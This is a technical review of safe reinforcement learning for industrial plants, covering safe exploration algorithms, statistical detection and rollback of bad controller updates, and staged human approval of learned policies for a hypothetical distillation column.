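*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that explores with one policy and keeps a cautious prior policy ready to take over at any time. The prior policy is trained offline or in a simulator to satisfy the constraint under every plausible model of the system. The exploring policy acts only as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within a set budget for constraint cost.

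Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost accumulated so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come. The forecast assumes that the system takes the proposed action and follows the prior policy from then on. It includes a penalty at every step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. The exploring policy may act only if

c_<t + γᵗQ(s_t, a_t) < d,

where c_<t is the accumulated cost and Q is the forecast. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

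Suppose the column has a cost budget of 10 and has accumulated a cost of 4, ignoring the discount factor. The exploring policy proposes more steam, with a predicted remaining cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the column gets the extra steam. If the accumulated cost later reaches 6, the same proposal brings the total to 11, and the prior policy acts instead.

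After each episode, SOOPER updates its model with the new data and trains the exploring policy in simulation on that model. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would have taken over on the real system. The exploring policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more.

Training also adds a bonus at each step proportional to the model's uncertainty, which leads the policy to visit poorly understood states. The resulting data shrink the uncertainty penalty in the cost forecast, so the prior policy has to take over less often. SOOPER explores while pursuing the task, whereas some earlier algorithms, including one by the same group, first explored without regard to reward and could perform very badly during that phase.

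Wendl and colleagues proved two theorems, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first keeps the expected discounted cost within the budget in every episode. The second bounds the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy by a multiple of

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. If Γ grows slowly enough with N, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

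The theorems assume independent Gaussian noise, dynamics that are smooth to a known degree, and uncertainty ranges that contain the true dynamics. They also require the prior policy to be safe from the usual starting states and, from any state, to incur no more expected cost than the best safe policy. The last condition is hard to meet on a plant, because exploration may lead to states that the prior policy has never operated in.

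In simulated tests, SOOPER kept within its constraints on all five tasks where the training dynamics differed from the real ones. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator. In results averaged over five repetitions, it satisfied the constraint throughout and earned about twice that policy's reward after training.

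The race car experiment is good evidence that the method can work on physical equipment with delays and noise. However, it used an ensemble of neural networks, and nobody can confirm that such a model meets the theorems' assumptions. The budget also limits only the average total cost, so it does not rule out a brief violation. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work.

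### Plants that never restart

The race car returned to a starting position after each run, but a continuous plant runs without such resets. Wendl and colleagues also leave open how to learn from one unbroken trajectory.

SOOPER does not carry over directly because of its discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 5 minutes, a violation one day into an episode counts for 5.5% of its full weight, and one after two days counts for 0.3%. If the column ran as one endless episode, the budget would soon give almost no protection. Engineers could start a new budget each midnight, but the exploring policy might leave the column in a state from which the prior policy could not stay within the new budget.

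*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents SageDynX, an algorithm that guarantees safety and near-optimal performance without resets, even when the dynamics are unknown at the start. The paper compares it with several earlier methods, none of which has all these properties.

Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, use a control invariant set for continuous operation. This is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the plant inside the set. A supervisor predicts the next state before each action. If that state would be outside the set, the policy retrains immediately. If the policy still finds no safe action after a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor takes one from a backup table.

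A state can lie outside this set even when every measurement is within its limits. For example, a tank's level may be below its limit now but certain to exceed it because the controller cannot cut the feed fast enough.

Bo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor, assuming that the model was perfect and the set was already known. On a real plant, both would need an allowance for error, which would make the set smaller.

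### Constraints that respond slowly

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy used during learning to be safe over an infinite horizon, because a controller cannot avoid a violation by stopping just before an unsafe state. Suppose the column's steam rises from 50% to 60% and, after the dead time, the temperature climbs steadily by 8 °C over the rest of the settling time. If the controller waits until 89.9 °C to cut the steam, the cut has no effect for another 10 minutes, by which time the temperature is about 90.6 °C.

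A constraint check with BCOOLER's 15-minute horizon would not have prevented this. Only 0.4 °C of the rise would appear within 15 minutes, so the move would pass the check even with a well-calibrated model. The forecast must be at least as long as the column's settling time. But longer forecasts are usually less certain, so the pessimistic check rejects more actions.

Luo and colleagues left slow decisions, such as the number of chillers to run, to hand-written rules. BCOOLER did not control the order in which chillers started, because operators could change it only every few weeks and had to balance the chillers' running time over a similar period. Equipment wear on the column might likewise need fixed limits that exploration cannot change.

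### Uncertainty ranges that are too narrow

Pessimism protects the plant only if the real result falls within the predicted range. Suppose the column's model predicts that 1% more steam raises the temperature by 0.65 to 0.95 °C, but the data justify a range twice as wide. The controller would allow 53% steam because the predicted maximum is 89.85 °C, even though 90.3 °C is plausible.

SafeOpt's original proof avoids this with extremely wide ranges. It sets their half-width at √β standard deviations, where

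β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ).

B limits how irregular the unknown function can be, γ measures how much the trials can reveal about it, and t is the number of trials. With δ = 5% and γ as low as 1, the range after 100 trials is about 360 standard deviations on either side, so nearly every new setting would look dangerous.

Later researchers derived tighter formulas, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that earlier implementations usually replaced the proven width with a constant such as 2, which removes the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that such shortcuts led to safety violations in a test with 10,000 runs of SafeOpt. A modern formula can restore the guarantee, but it still requires a value for B, which engineers generally do not know.

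The standard ranges assume that noise has the same spread everywhere and few extreme values, but a plant sensor may be noisier at high flow. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends SafeOpt's ranges to other kinds of noise.

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake because they learn from the same data. If ten networks all ignore the action, as BCOOLER's early ones often did, their predictions for an untried setpoint could agree closely and all be wrong. Wendl and colleagues found their ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but they tested them on other systems and with more varied data.

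Changes in the plant are also a problem for SafeOpt and SOOPER. Both keep only the values that fall within every range so far, so their ranges can shrink but never widen. This is reasonable if the plant stays the same, but on a fouling column, a range that was correct in January could exclude the true temperature by July. Engineers would have to discard old ranges or widen them as they age.

Engineers can check calibration by counting how often new measurements fall outside their predicted ranges. If the model estimates the standard deviation of its errors at half the true value, measurements will exceed an upper bound set two estimated standard deviations above the prediction about 16% of the time instead of 2%. This check only tests the model under conditions the plant has already experienced, so it is less informative about the next untried setpoint.

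### Safe regions that never expand

Ranges that are too wide can stop learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a safe prior policy always leaves at least one policy available, but learning can still stop if no available policy would provide enough new information.

Learning is especially likely to stall when a column runs close to its limit. If the column normally runs at 89.5 °C and 1% more steam could add 1.2 °C, the largest permitted steam increase is about 0.4%. That increase is expected to add only 0.3 °C, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances. Plants often earn the most near a limit, so this problem may be greatest at the most profitable operating point.

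Engineers could lower the temperature for a few days to make room for larger trials, though the plant would lose some product. They could also use physical knowledge to narrow the range, such as a heat balance that bounds the effect of extra steam. Sometimes the constraints are too strict. Luo and colleagues found several such cases when the rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to take. They worked with the supplier of the building controls to relax those constraints.

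### How much optimism to use

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* examines whether engineers should fix the balance between optimism and pessimism before deployment. The paper measures optimism by the reward a policy's model predicts, and pessimism by how well the policy avoids uncertain actions. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in training, but the most optimistic policy did best when the task's dynamics and rewards had changed.

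The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different balances. Online, it selects one policy at each step based on the current state and fine-tunes only that one. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, HiP3 averaged 77.3 on 12 changed tasks, compared with 59.4 for the best alternative in the main comparison. Replacing the pool with a single policy lowered the average score on every changed task. No single balance was best throughout, since even the most frequently selected policy ran for only 42% of steps on average.

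These were simulated robots without safety constraints. HiP3 also tried the policies on the new task before choosing which ones to use, and on a plant those trials could be dangerous. Ranking the policies from data instead lowered the average score on four tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4. Switching policies at every step would also be a problem on the column, where the effects of about two dozen decisions overlap.

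The result supports more optimism about reward after the plant changes, for instance when cleaning a heat exchanger may have made new setpoints worthwhile, but not less pessimism about constraints. The change also makes old temperature predictions less reliable, so the controller should widen their ranges until it has new data.

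## Detecting a bad update and rolling it back

Cautious exploration and small updates make a bad policy less likely, but some bad updates will still reach the plant. The damage depends on how soon software or staff detect the problem and return control to an earlier policy or to the incumbent controller. An update that pushes the distillation column towards its temperature limit shows up within hours, while one that wastes 2 units a day can go unnoticed for months. A plant therefore needs triggers that respond quickly to danger, as well as slower ones that track cost and quality.

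### Fast triggers

The simplest fast trigger is a threshold on the constraint margin, set high enough to allow for the temperature continuing to rise during the dead time. If the limiter allows the column's policy to add 3.75% steam in 2 hours, the temperature can rise by about 0.3 °C in the 10 minutes before a cut takes effect. A trigger at 1 °C would leave about 0.7 °C of margin, provided the restored controller removes the extra steam at once.

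An oscillation trigger can catch instability before the plant nears any limit. In the heated tank that a small update made unstable, an error of 0.1 degrees took 12 steps to pass 1 degree. A rule that reverts the update after three successive swings, each above 0.2 degrees and larger than the last, would act at the sixth step, when the error is 0.33 degrees. A jump in the number of alarms, or in the share of proposals that the limiter changes, can also give early warning.

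Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a trigger based on accumulated error. Their learning algorithm chose the gains of a PID loop, ran the loop for an episode of 200 seconds and then updated itself. Beforehand, they ran a sluggish but stable PID controller and recorded its total squared error over an episode, R. In every later episode, a supervisor added up the squared errors so far and restored the baseline gains as soon as

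e₀² + e₁² + … + e_t² > λR,

where λ is at least 1. The baseline controlled the rest of the episode. The algorithm received the resulting poor score, which discouraged it from trying similar gains again.

In a simulation with λ = 1, the score (the negative of the total squared error) fell as low as −40 in quite a few episodes without the supervisor, but never below −20 with it. Lakhani and colleagues then slowly raised the simulated process's response to control actions by two thirds. The algorithm recovered its performance, but the fixed baseline did not.

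On a plant without episodes, a running total would eventually pass any threshold, so engineers would need a moving window, such as the last 2 hours. The stability proof also assumes that the baseline can recover the process from any state the bad gains leave it in. That may be false for a reactor close to a runaway reaction.

### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture deals with this problem by checking each action before the plant receives it. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified baseline controller. The baseline can guarantee safety only from certain states, called its recoverable region. If an action would take the plant outside that region within one time step, the baseline takes over.

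*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the design to neural networks that keep learning. In one simulation, a rover crossed an obstacle field at up to 0.8 metres a second. The baseline controller brakes the rover, which needs 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. A safety distance and an allowance for gaps between sensors raise the threshold to 0.41 metres, so at full speed the baseline takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within that distance. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so the two controllers don't keep swapping.

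While the baseline drives, the network proposes actions in shadow mode. A simulator predicts the result of each proposal, and the network trains on these predictions, with a large penalty for actions that would leave the recoverable region. The baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone on 1,000 runs. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Progress was uneven, and after 20,000 updates the average score was lower than before retraining.

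Many plants have no simulator good enough for training. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) recommends training on the baseline controller's actions while it is in control, which requires no simulation.

On the column, the recoverable region would depend on recent steam moves as well as the current temperature, because some of the effects of those moves have not yet appeared. The architecture also protects only safety, so a policy that wastes 2 units a day could stay inside the recoverable region indefinitely.

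### How long a small loss takes to detect

Suppose engineers alternate the old and new policies and compare their daily costs. They want a 5% chance of rejecting a policy that is equally good, and an 80% chance of catching one that costs Δ more. Each policy then needs

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 0.842)²/Δ²

days, where σ is the standard deviation of daily cost. The two numbers are the normal-distribution cutoffs for 5% and 80%. With σ = 5 and Δ = 2, n is about 77 days per policy, or five months in all. If correcting for weather and feed reduces σ to 2, n falls to 13 days. A loss of 10 units a day would take only about 3 days per policy to detect even without the correction.

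These test lengths limit how often a plant can update its policy if engineers want to test every version. A 154-day test allows two updates a year, and a 26-day test allows 14. Engineers could not test nightly versions individually at this standard, but each month they could compare the current version with a frozen copy from the month before.

The delay is acceptable when the loss is small. Running the worse policy for 77 days loses 154 units, equivalent to about a day and a half of operation.

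### Cumulative-sum charts

A test of fixed length is slow to reject a very bad update, and it ends before a policy that started well can go wrong. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps checking. If x_t is the cost on day t and μ₀ is the usual cost, the chart tracks

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ₀)/σ − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. A day adds to the sum only if its cost is more than k standard deviations above the usual level. Cheap days lower the sum but never below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later loss.

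Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the loss that matters, measured in standard deviations. Among charts with equally frequent false alarms, the chart with this k detects a loss of that size soonest. For a loss of one standard deviation, a common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with a standard deviation of 5, the same as the column's. The average rises from 50 to 56.5 at the eighth observation, and the chart raises an alarm at the twelfth, although no single observation is more than three standard deviations from 50. The chart's sum had been above zero since the second observation, so an engineer who assumed the trouble started when the sum left zero would blame an update made six observations too early.

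The same chapter gives average delays for this chart and for a simpler one that raises an alarm when a single day is more than three standard deviations from normal. With the column's standard deviation of 5, they are:

| Rise in daily cost | Days to alarm, single-day limit | Days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 2.5 units | 155 | 38 |
| 5 units | 44 | 10 |
| 15 units | 2.0 | 2.6 |

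Both charts signal falls in cost as well as rises. A CUSUM chart that signals only rises gives a false alarm about every 930 days. A column that loses 5 units a day, or one standard deviation, loses about 52 units before the alarm. A loss of 2 units a day takes about 60 days to detect, or 42 if engineers set k to 0.2 and raise h to keep false alarms equally rare. If they also correct for weather and feed, the standard deviation falls to 2 units a day, and a loss of that size takes about 10 days to detect.

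Right after an update, engineers can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This shortens the average delay for a one-standard-deviation loss from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms on the two-sided chart falls only from 465 days to 430. The method suits occasional updates, because evidence could never build up if engineers reset the sum after every nightly update.

### Tests that stay valid when checked every day

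Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day makes a false positive more likely. If engineers run a two-sided 5% test after each of 100 days, the probability of at least one false positive is about 37%. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes a common mistake in which someone collects more data because a new policy looks promising but the result is inconclusive. The sample size then depends on the results, so the usual confidence interval is no longer valid.

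A confidence sequence avoids this with a range C_n for every sample size n, such that

P(the true value lies in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

Engineers can check it daily and stop whenever they like. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version for measurements between 0 and 1. It allots an error probability of δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth check, so that all the checks together use up δ, and sets the range at

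average ± √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)).

The drawback is that the range is wide. If the column's daily cost always lies between 80 and 120, the range with δ = 5% takes about 4,200 days to shrink to ±2 units, because the formula uses only those bounds and doesn't account for how little the cost usually varies. With a similar formula for normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 5, the range takes about 180 days to shrink that far.

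An e-process is often quicker. It works like a bet against the claim that the new policy is no worse than the old one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys methods of this kind. Suppose the column runs each policy for one day in every two, and D is the new policy's cost minus the old one's. Engineers start with one unit of imaginary money and multiply it after each pair of days by

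exp(0.04(D − 1)).

The constants suit a loss of 2 units and a standard deviation of 5. If the policies are equally good, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the new policy is 2 units worse, the money reaches 20 after about 80 pairs on average, close to the fixed test's 77. If it is 10 units worse, about 9 pairs are enough.

However, the money shrinks while the policy performs well. After 100 pairs without a difference, it has typically fallen to about 2% of its starting value, so a policy that then goes bad takes about 100 pairs longer to catch. *E-detectors* (2022) combines many such bets, including some that start later. This controls the average time between false alarms even when the data are not independent or identically distributed. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the CUSUM version needs only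 constant computing time and memory for each basic detector.

Engineers could instead limit the probability of ever having a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often delays detection. For a plant that runs for decades, an occasional false alarm is acceptable if it means bad updates are detected sooner.

Confidence sequences can also help evaluate an update before it controls the plant. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) proposes gated deployment, which holds back a new policy while data from the current one gradually narrow the estimate of the new policy's value. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences to compare several policies. Both papers deal with decisions that don't affect later ones. On the column, with 288 linked decisions a day, the importance weights would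 make the confidence ranges far too wide.

### Correlated costs

The calculations so far assume that the column's daily costs are independent, but hot weather or a poor batch of feed can raise costs for several days in a row. A CUSUM chart adds up these correlated errors and signals a lasting loss when the rise is only temporary. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, explain that positive correlation usually increases the variance of the charted quantity, so alarm limits designed for independent data are too narrow.

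Tyagi and Yadav (2021), in *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process*, simulated a chart that applies CUSUM to a moving average. With a fixed threshold, the average interval between false alarms fell from 631 observations to 72 as the correlation between neighbouring observations rose from 0 to 0.72. A higher threshold restores the interval but slows detection. They also report that an ordinary CUSUM chart set to one false alarm per 370 observations took 12 observations to detect a one-standard-deviation change when the correlation was 0.2, and 33 when it was 0.72.

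The effect of correlation on false alarms depends on the chart. Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003) found in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts* that correlation makes false alarms rarer on a chart that compares single observations with a limit of three standard deviations. Extreme observations then come in clusters, with longer gaps between the clusters.

Another approach is to predict each day's cost from the day before and chart the prediction errors, which are roughly independent if the model is good. But the predictions soon adjust to a lasting rise in cost. If the model carries forward 90% of yesterday's deviation, a 5-unit rise produces an error of 5 units on the first day and only 0.5 on later days. A chart that misses the rise on the first day may take a long time to detect it. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) adds that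 staff find prediction errors harder to interpret than the original measurements.

*Influence of the sampling interval, decision limit and autocorrelation* shows that measuring more often with a higher threshold can greatly reduce false alarms without delaying real ones, even if neighbouring measurements become moderately correlated. The column's engineers could therefore chart 2-hour costs instead of daily ones.

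When results on nearby days are correlated, alternating the old and new policies lets engineers detect a loss with fewer days of data. Suppose neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day. If engineers ran each policy in one long block, they would need about 230 days of each to detect a 2-unit loss. If they instead ran both policies in every two-day period, in random order, much of the shared variation would cancel and they would need only about 39 days of each.

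### Telling a bad update from a changed plant

Cost may rise for reasons unrelated to the update. After 125 days, fouling has added 2.5 units to the column's daily cost. That equals the CUSUM chart's allowance of half a standard deviation, so alarms will become frequent even if the policy is perfect.

Running the old policy from time to time can identify the cause. Suppose the column cost 100 a day before the update and now costs 102 under the new policy:

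| Old policy's cost now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 100 | The update is bad |
| 102 | The plant has changed and the update made no difference |
| 104 | The plant has changed and the update helps |

An engineer who compared only the costs before and after the update would see a 2-unit loss in all three cases. In the last case, rolling back would waste 2 units a day.

BCOOLER and the rules alternated daily, but operators can run the old policy less often if it is probably worse. Running the old policy one day in five lengthens the test needed to detect a 2-unit loss from 155 days to about 242, including 48 under the old policy.

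A reference model can reduce the need to run the old policy. It predicts what the old policy would have cost, given the weather, the feed and the time since the last cleaning, and engineers chart the difference from the actual cost. The model's inputs must exclude anything the policy affects. If the new policy wastes steam and the model uses steam flow as an input, the model will predict the higher cost and the chart won't show the loss. The predictions also become unreliable when the plant enters conditions that never occurred under the old policy.

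### A test designed for deployed policies

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test for trained policies in service. It uses only the rewards, so it needs no model of the plant. First, they record the rewards of a fixed policy over many episodes while it works well. From these they estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the reward varies at each time step and how the steps are correlated. The test statistic is

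1ᵀΣ⁻¹X,

where X is the list of new rewards and 1 is a vector of ones. If the steps are independent, this simply gives less weight to the noisier ones.

Suppose the column's costs have a standard deviation of 1 unit at night and 4.9 units by day, or 5 units for the daily total. A bad update adds 1 unit to both the night and day costs. Detecting this by comparing total costs takes 77 days per policy, but the weighted test takes only about 12 because it gives more weight to the night costs, which vary less.

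The weighting can also make the test register an improvement when total cost has risen, as when an update adds 3 units by day and saves 0.5 at night. Greenberg and Mannor ran into this problem when they lengthened a simulated pendulum, and found that running their test alongside ordinary ones was more reliable.

To control false alarms, they assemble artificial histories by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference data. They run the complete schedule of tests on each history and choose the threshold at which 5% of histories produce at least one alarm. This accounts for repeated testing and correlation within episodes. In simulations of a pendulum and two robots, the false-alarm rate was close to 5%. The new tests detected every increase in the penalty on control actions, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test of the average reward missed the change even when the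 penalty had tripled.

The method would be harder to use on a continuous plant. The reference data covered 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results on one robot. If each day counts as an episode, 300 episodes would take most of a year. The test also assumes that the policy is fixed and that episodes are independent, so it suits a frozen policy better than one that is retrained every night.

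### Restoring an earlier version

After a fast trigger, control should usually go to the incumbent, which has the longest record of handling upsets. After a slow alarm, engineers can restore the latest learned version that passed a full test. The previous night's version is a poor choice because a CUSUM alarm may come ten nightly updates after the fault appeared.

Choosing the version with the lowest cost on a single day is no better. If 30 equally good versions each run for a day, the lowest cost will be about 10 units below the average by luck alone. Bozkurt and colleagues select the best version from any stage of fine-tuning. Plant operators could do the same only if they kept the old versions and had enough data on each.

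Restoring the policy network alone may not be enough. If the value network still overrates 52% steam, the next night's training will push the restored policy back towards 52%. The inputs also need their old scaling. Suppose the software subtracts a running average from the temperature, and that average has risen from 87 to 88 °C. The restored policy would then receive the same input at 88 °C that it used to receive at 87 °C. Engineers should therefore save both networks, the training algorithm's internal state and all the scaling values as one version.

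Even after a rollback, engineers should keep the replay buffer's records from the bad period, except any corrupted by a faulty sensor or lost connection, because they are real evidence of how the controller's actions affected the plant. Phan and colleagues found that retraining was more stable when they started from the original training buffer instead of an empty one.

The buffer should also keep rejected proposals with a penalty, as in the simulated drone tests. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues found that a policy trained only on the baseline's replacement actions later proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while a policy trained on the penalised proposals never did.

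Handing control back to the restored policy can itself disturb the plant. If the bad policy has raised the steam to 54% and the restored one would set it to 50%, an immediate switch cuts it by 4 points. Bumpless transfer starts the restored controller at the current setpoint and moves away from it gradually. For a PID controller, the software sets the accumulated-error term so that the first output matches the current one. A policy with memory must first process the last few hours of measurements. At 0.5 points per decision, the steam would reach 50% in about 40 minutes. If high temperature caused the rollback, the looser limit on steam cuts should apply instead, and the steam would reach 50% in one decision.

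After a rollback, the bad policy's last moves continue to affect the column for 2 hours, so cost triggers should ignore that period while constraint triggers stay active. Each controller should run for at least one settling time unless a constraint is at risk, because switching too quickly between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each is stable alone. Partly for this reason, Lakhani and colleagues changed the PID gains only between episodes, except for emergency returns to the baseline.

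A gap between the thresholds for leaving and resuming a policy also prevents repeated switching, as on the rover. For some systems, Phan and colleagues instead returned control to the network only if a simulation predicted no new takeover within a set time. In the original simplex architecture, the rejected controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it. Leaving it off is sensible after a bad update, because the same policy will probably fail again in the same conditions.

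### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back an update changes only the controller's future actions. If a laboratory tests the column's product once a day, up to a day's output may be off-specification before anyone knows, and the plant will have to reprocess or discard it. Any damaged equipment will also need repair.

Some actions also have effects that no later action can cancel. Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller can stop the pump but can't remove insulin already in the body, so it has to take over before an excessive dose. Similarly, restoring a good policy in a chemical reactor is too late once the reactor's heat output exceeds its maximum cooling.

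A bad policy may also leave the plant in a state outside the old policy's training data. If the old policy learned from records with steam between 48% and 52%, its response at 56% steam and 91 °C is an extrapolation. The incumbent controller or an operator should bring the column back to conditions covered by those records before the old policy takes over.

An old version also loses value as the plant changes. Suppose fouling raises an old version's daily cost by 0.02 units for each day since it was last trained, while the bad update has adapted to the fouling but wastes 2 units a day. Restoring a version from 60 days ago then saves only 0.8 units a day, and restoring one from 100 days ago saves nothing.

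## Approval of updates by operators and engineers

Rollback helps only after a bad policy has acted on the plant. Engineers can check a new version before it controls the plant, but a thorough check takes weeks, and nightly retraining produces 365 versions a year.

### Six stages of approval

A new version can pass through six stages, each of which gives it more influence over the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar progression, from dedicated test equipment to realistic non-production systems and then to the plant itself. On the hypothetical distillation column, a schedule might look like this:

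| Stage | Who decides | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past data | Control engineer | Prediction errors and predicted effects of setpoint changes | 1 day |
| Comparison of old and new actions | Control and process engineers | Cases where the two versions differ most | 1 day |
| Shadow mode | Control engineer, with comments from operators | Proposals made on live measurements | 2 weeks |
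| Recommendations entered by hand | Operator for each move, operations manager for the stage | Accepted and refused moves, and the plant's response | 4 weeks |
| Closed loop within narrow limits | Operations manager and safety engineer | Constraint margins, interventions and cost | 4 weeks |
| Wider limits | The same people, after a new hazard review | Behaviour near the old limits | 4 weeks per step |

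The first five stages take about ten weeks, so about five versions a year could go through them one after another. The early stages can overlap, because any number of candidates can run on stored data or in shadow mode at once, but only one version at a time can control the column.

### BCOOLER's sensitivity tests

The cooling-plant controller BCOOLER chose setpoints by predicting their effects, so its engineers had to know whether those predictions were right. In early versions, the value network's predictions did not depend on the setpoints. Its prediction error did not reveal this, because the old controller had nearly always taken the same actions, so a network could predict the results from the state alone.

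Luo and colleagues used sensitivity tests to find errors in their networks' predictions. They changed one action at a recorded moment, kept every other input the same, and compared the predicted effect with the one they expected from expert knowledge and historical data. For example, in mild weather two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW), but less at 800 tons. The networks should therefore have predicted a saving when a test removed the second chiller at low load, but the early networks predicted no change.

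To fix this, the team cut the network's inputs to 50 of the 176 available measurements and used separate parts of the network for different predictions. These changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted in exchange for a network that responded correctly to actions.

The team eventually had a few dozen expected relationships and too many automatically generated tests to read one by one. They combined the results into a single score:

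score = average over relationships of (average |predicted change − expected change| / scale).

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. It is quick enough for daily use, but because it is an average, it can hide one serious error. For example, a network with an error of 0.1 on 29 relationships and 1.5 on the thirtieth, the effect of steam on temperature, scores 0.147. That is slightly better than a network with an error of 0.15 on all thirty. Engineers should therefore also set a separate pass mark for every relationship that affects a constraint.

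The tests also depend on the expected answers being correct. Fouling could change how much extra steam raises the column's temperature, and an outdated test would then reject a correct network. Changing one action at a time also misses the effects of combinations, such as extra steam together with extra reflux.

### Comparing actions and running in shadow mode

A network can pass its sensitivity tests and still lead to odd decisions, so engineers also compare the old and new versions' setpoints on the same stored states. A year of column records contains about 105,000 decisions. If the versions differ by more than half a percentage point of steam in 1% of them, an engineer has 1,050 cases to examine, which would take 35 hours at two minutes each. If software grouped neighbouring cases into 40 incidents, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours.

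Running a policy in shadow mode under live conditions can expose missing measurements, a sensor in the wrong units or a policy that responds too slowly. BCOOLER, for instance, had to choose its actions within a minute of receiving new measurements. Luo and colleagues found some data faults only by watching the controller closely in operation or after the plant had switched it off.

The main weakness of shadow mode is that the candidate's actions never affect the plant. Suppose a candidate always proposes 0.1 points more steam than the current setpoint. In shadow mode the old policy keeps the steam near 50%, so the log shows a difference of only 0.1 points at every decision, which looks harmless. If the candidate were in control, it would make 24 such moves in 2 hours and add 2.4 points, enough to raise the temperature by 1.9 °C. Engineers can check for this drift by simulating the candidate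 and the column together before the candidate takes control.

When operators enter a candidate policy's recommendations by hand, they can check each move while testing the policy on the real plant. At one minute per recommendation, the column's 288 daily decisions would take almost five hours of an operator's time. ENEOS spent six months on this stage for its butadiene column, which is practical for a policy that will then run for years. The results also reflect the operators' judgment, so if they refuse the worst 5% of recommendations, the plant's record will look better than it would have under the policy alone.

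In the first closed-loop stage, a limiter could keep the steam between 49% and 51%. Good results within those limits are weak evidence of how the policy behaves at 53%, so each widening of the limits needs its own trial. The Chinese data-centre trial instead expanded by adding cooling units in steps.

### Management of change in the United States

US law already requires plants to review changes to hazardous processes. The workplace-safety rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), covers listed chemicals above set quantities and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It would apply to many distillation columns but usually not to an office building's cooling plant.

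Before any change to the process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider five things:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it

Affected operators must also be told about the change and trained in it before the affected part of the process starts up. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, *Management of change*, lists the same five considerations.

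The rule has no special provision for software that changes itself. Its non-mandatory appendix counts computer program revisions as equipment changes and experimentation as a source of changes in process technology. It also lets operators adjust the process freely within established limits and requires review only for operation outside them. A learned policy that moves the steam setpoint within those limits is therefore doing what an operator could do without approval. Replacing the network that chooses the moves looks more like a program revision.

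Employers might argue that a retrained network is a "replacement in kind", which the rule exempts and defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The argument would be stronger if the specification set testable limits on the network's behaviour rather than describing only its size and inputs. A plant would be wise to settle the question with its regulator before relying on the exemption.

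The appendix accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person for minor, well-understood changes. For complex changes, it suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from operations, maintenance and safety staff. Temporary changes have caused several catastrophes, so they need a time limit and a check that the plant has returned to its original condition. A 30-day trial of a new policy is a temporary change and should have both.

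### The EU AI Act

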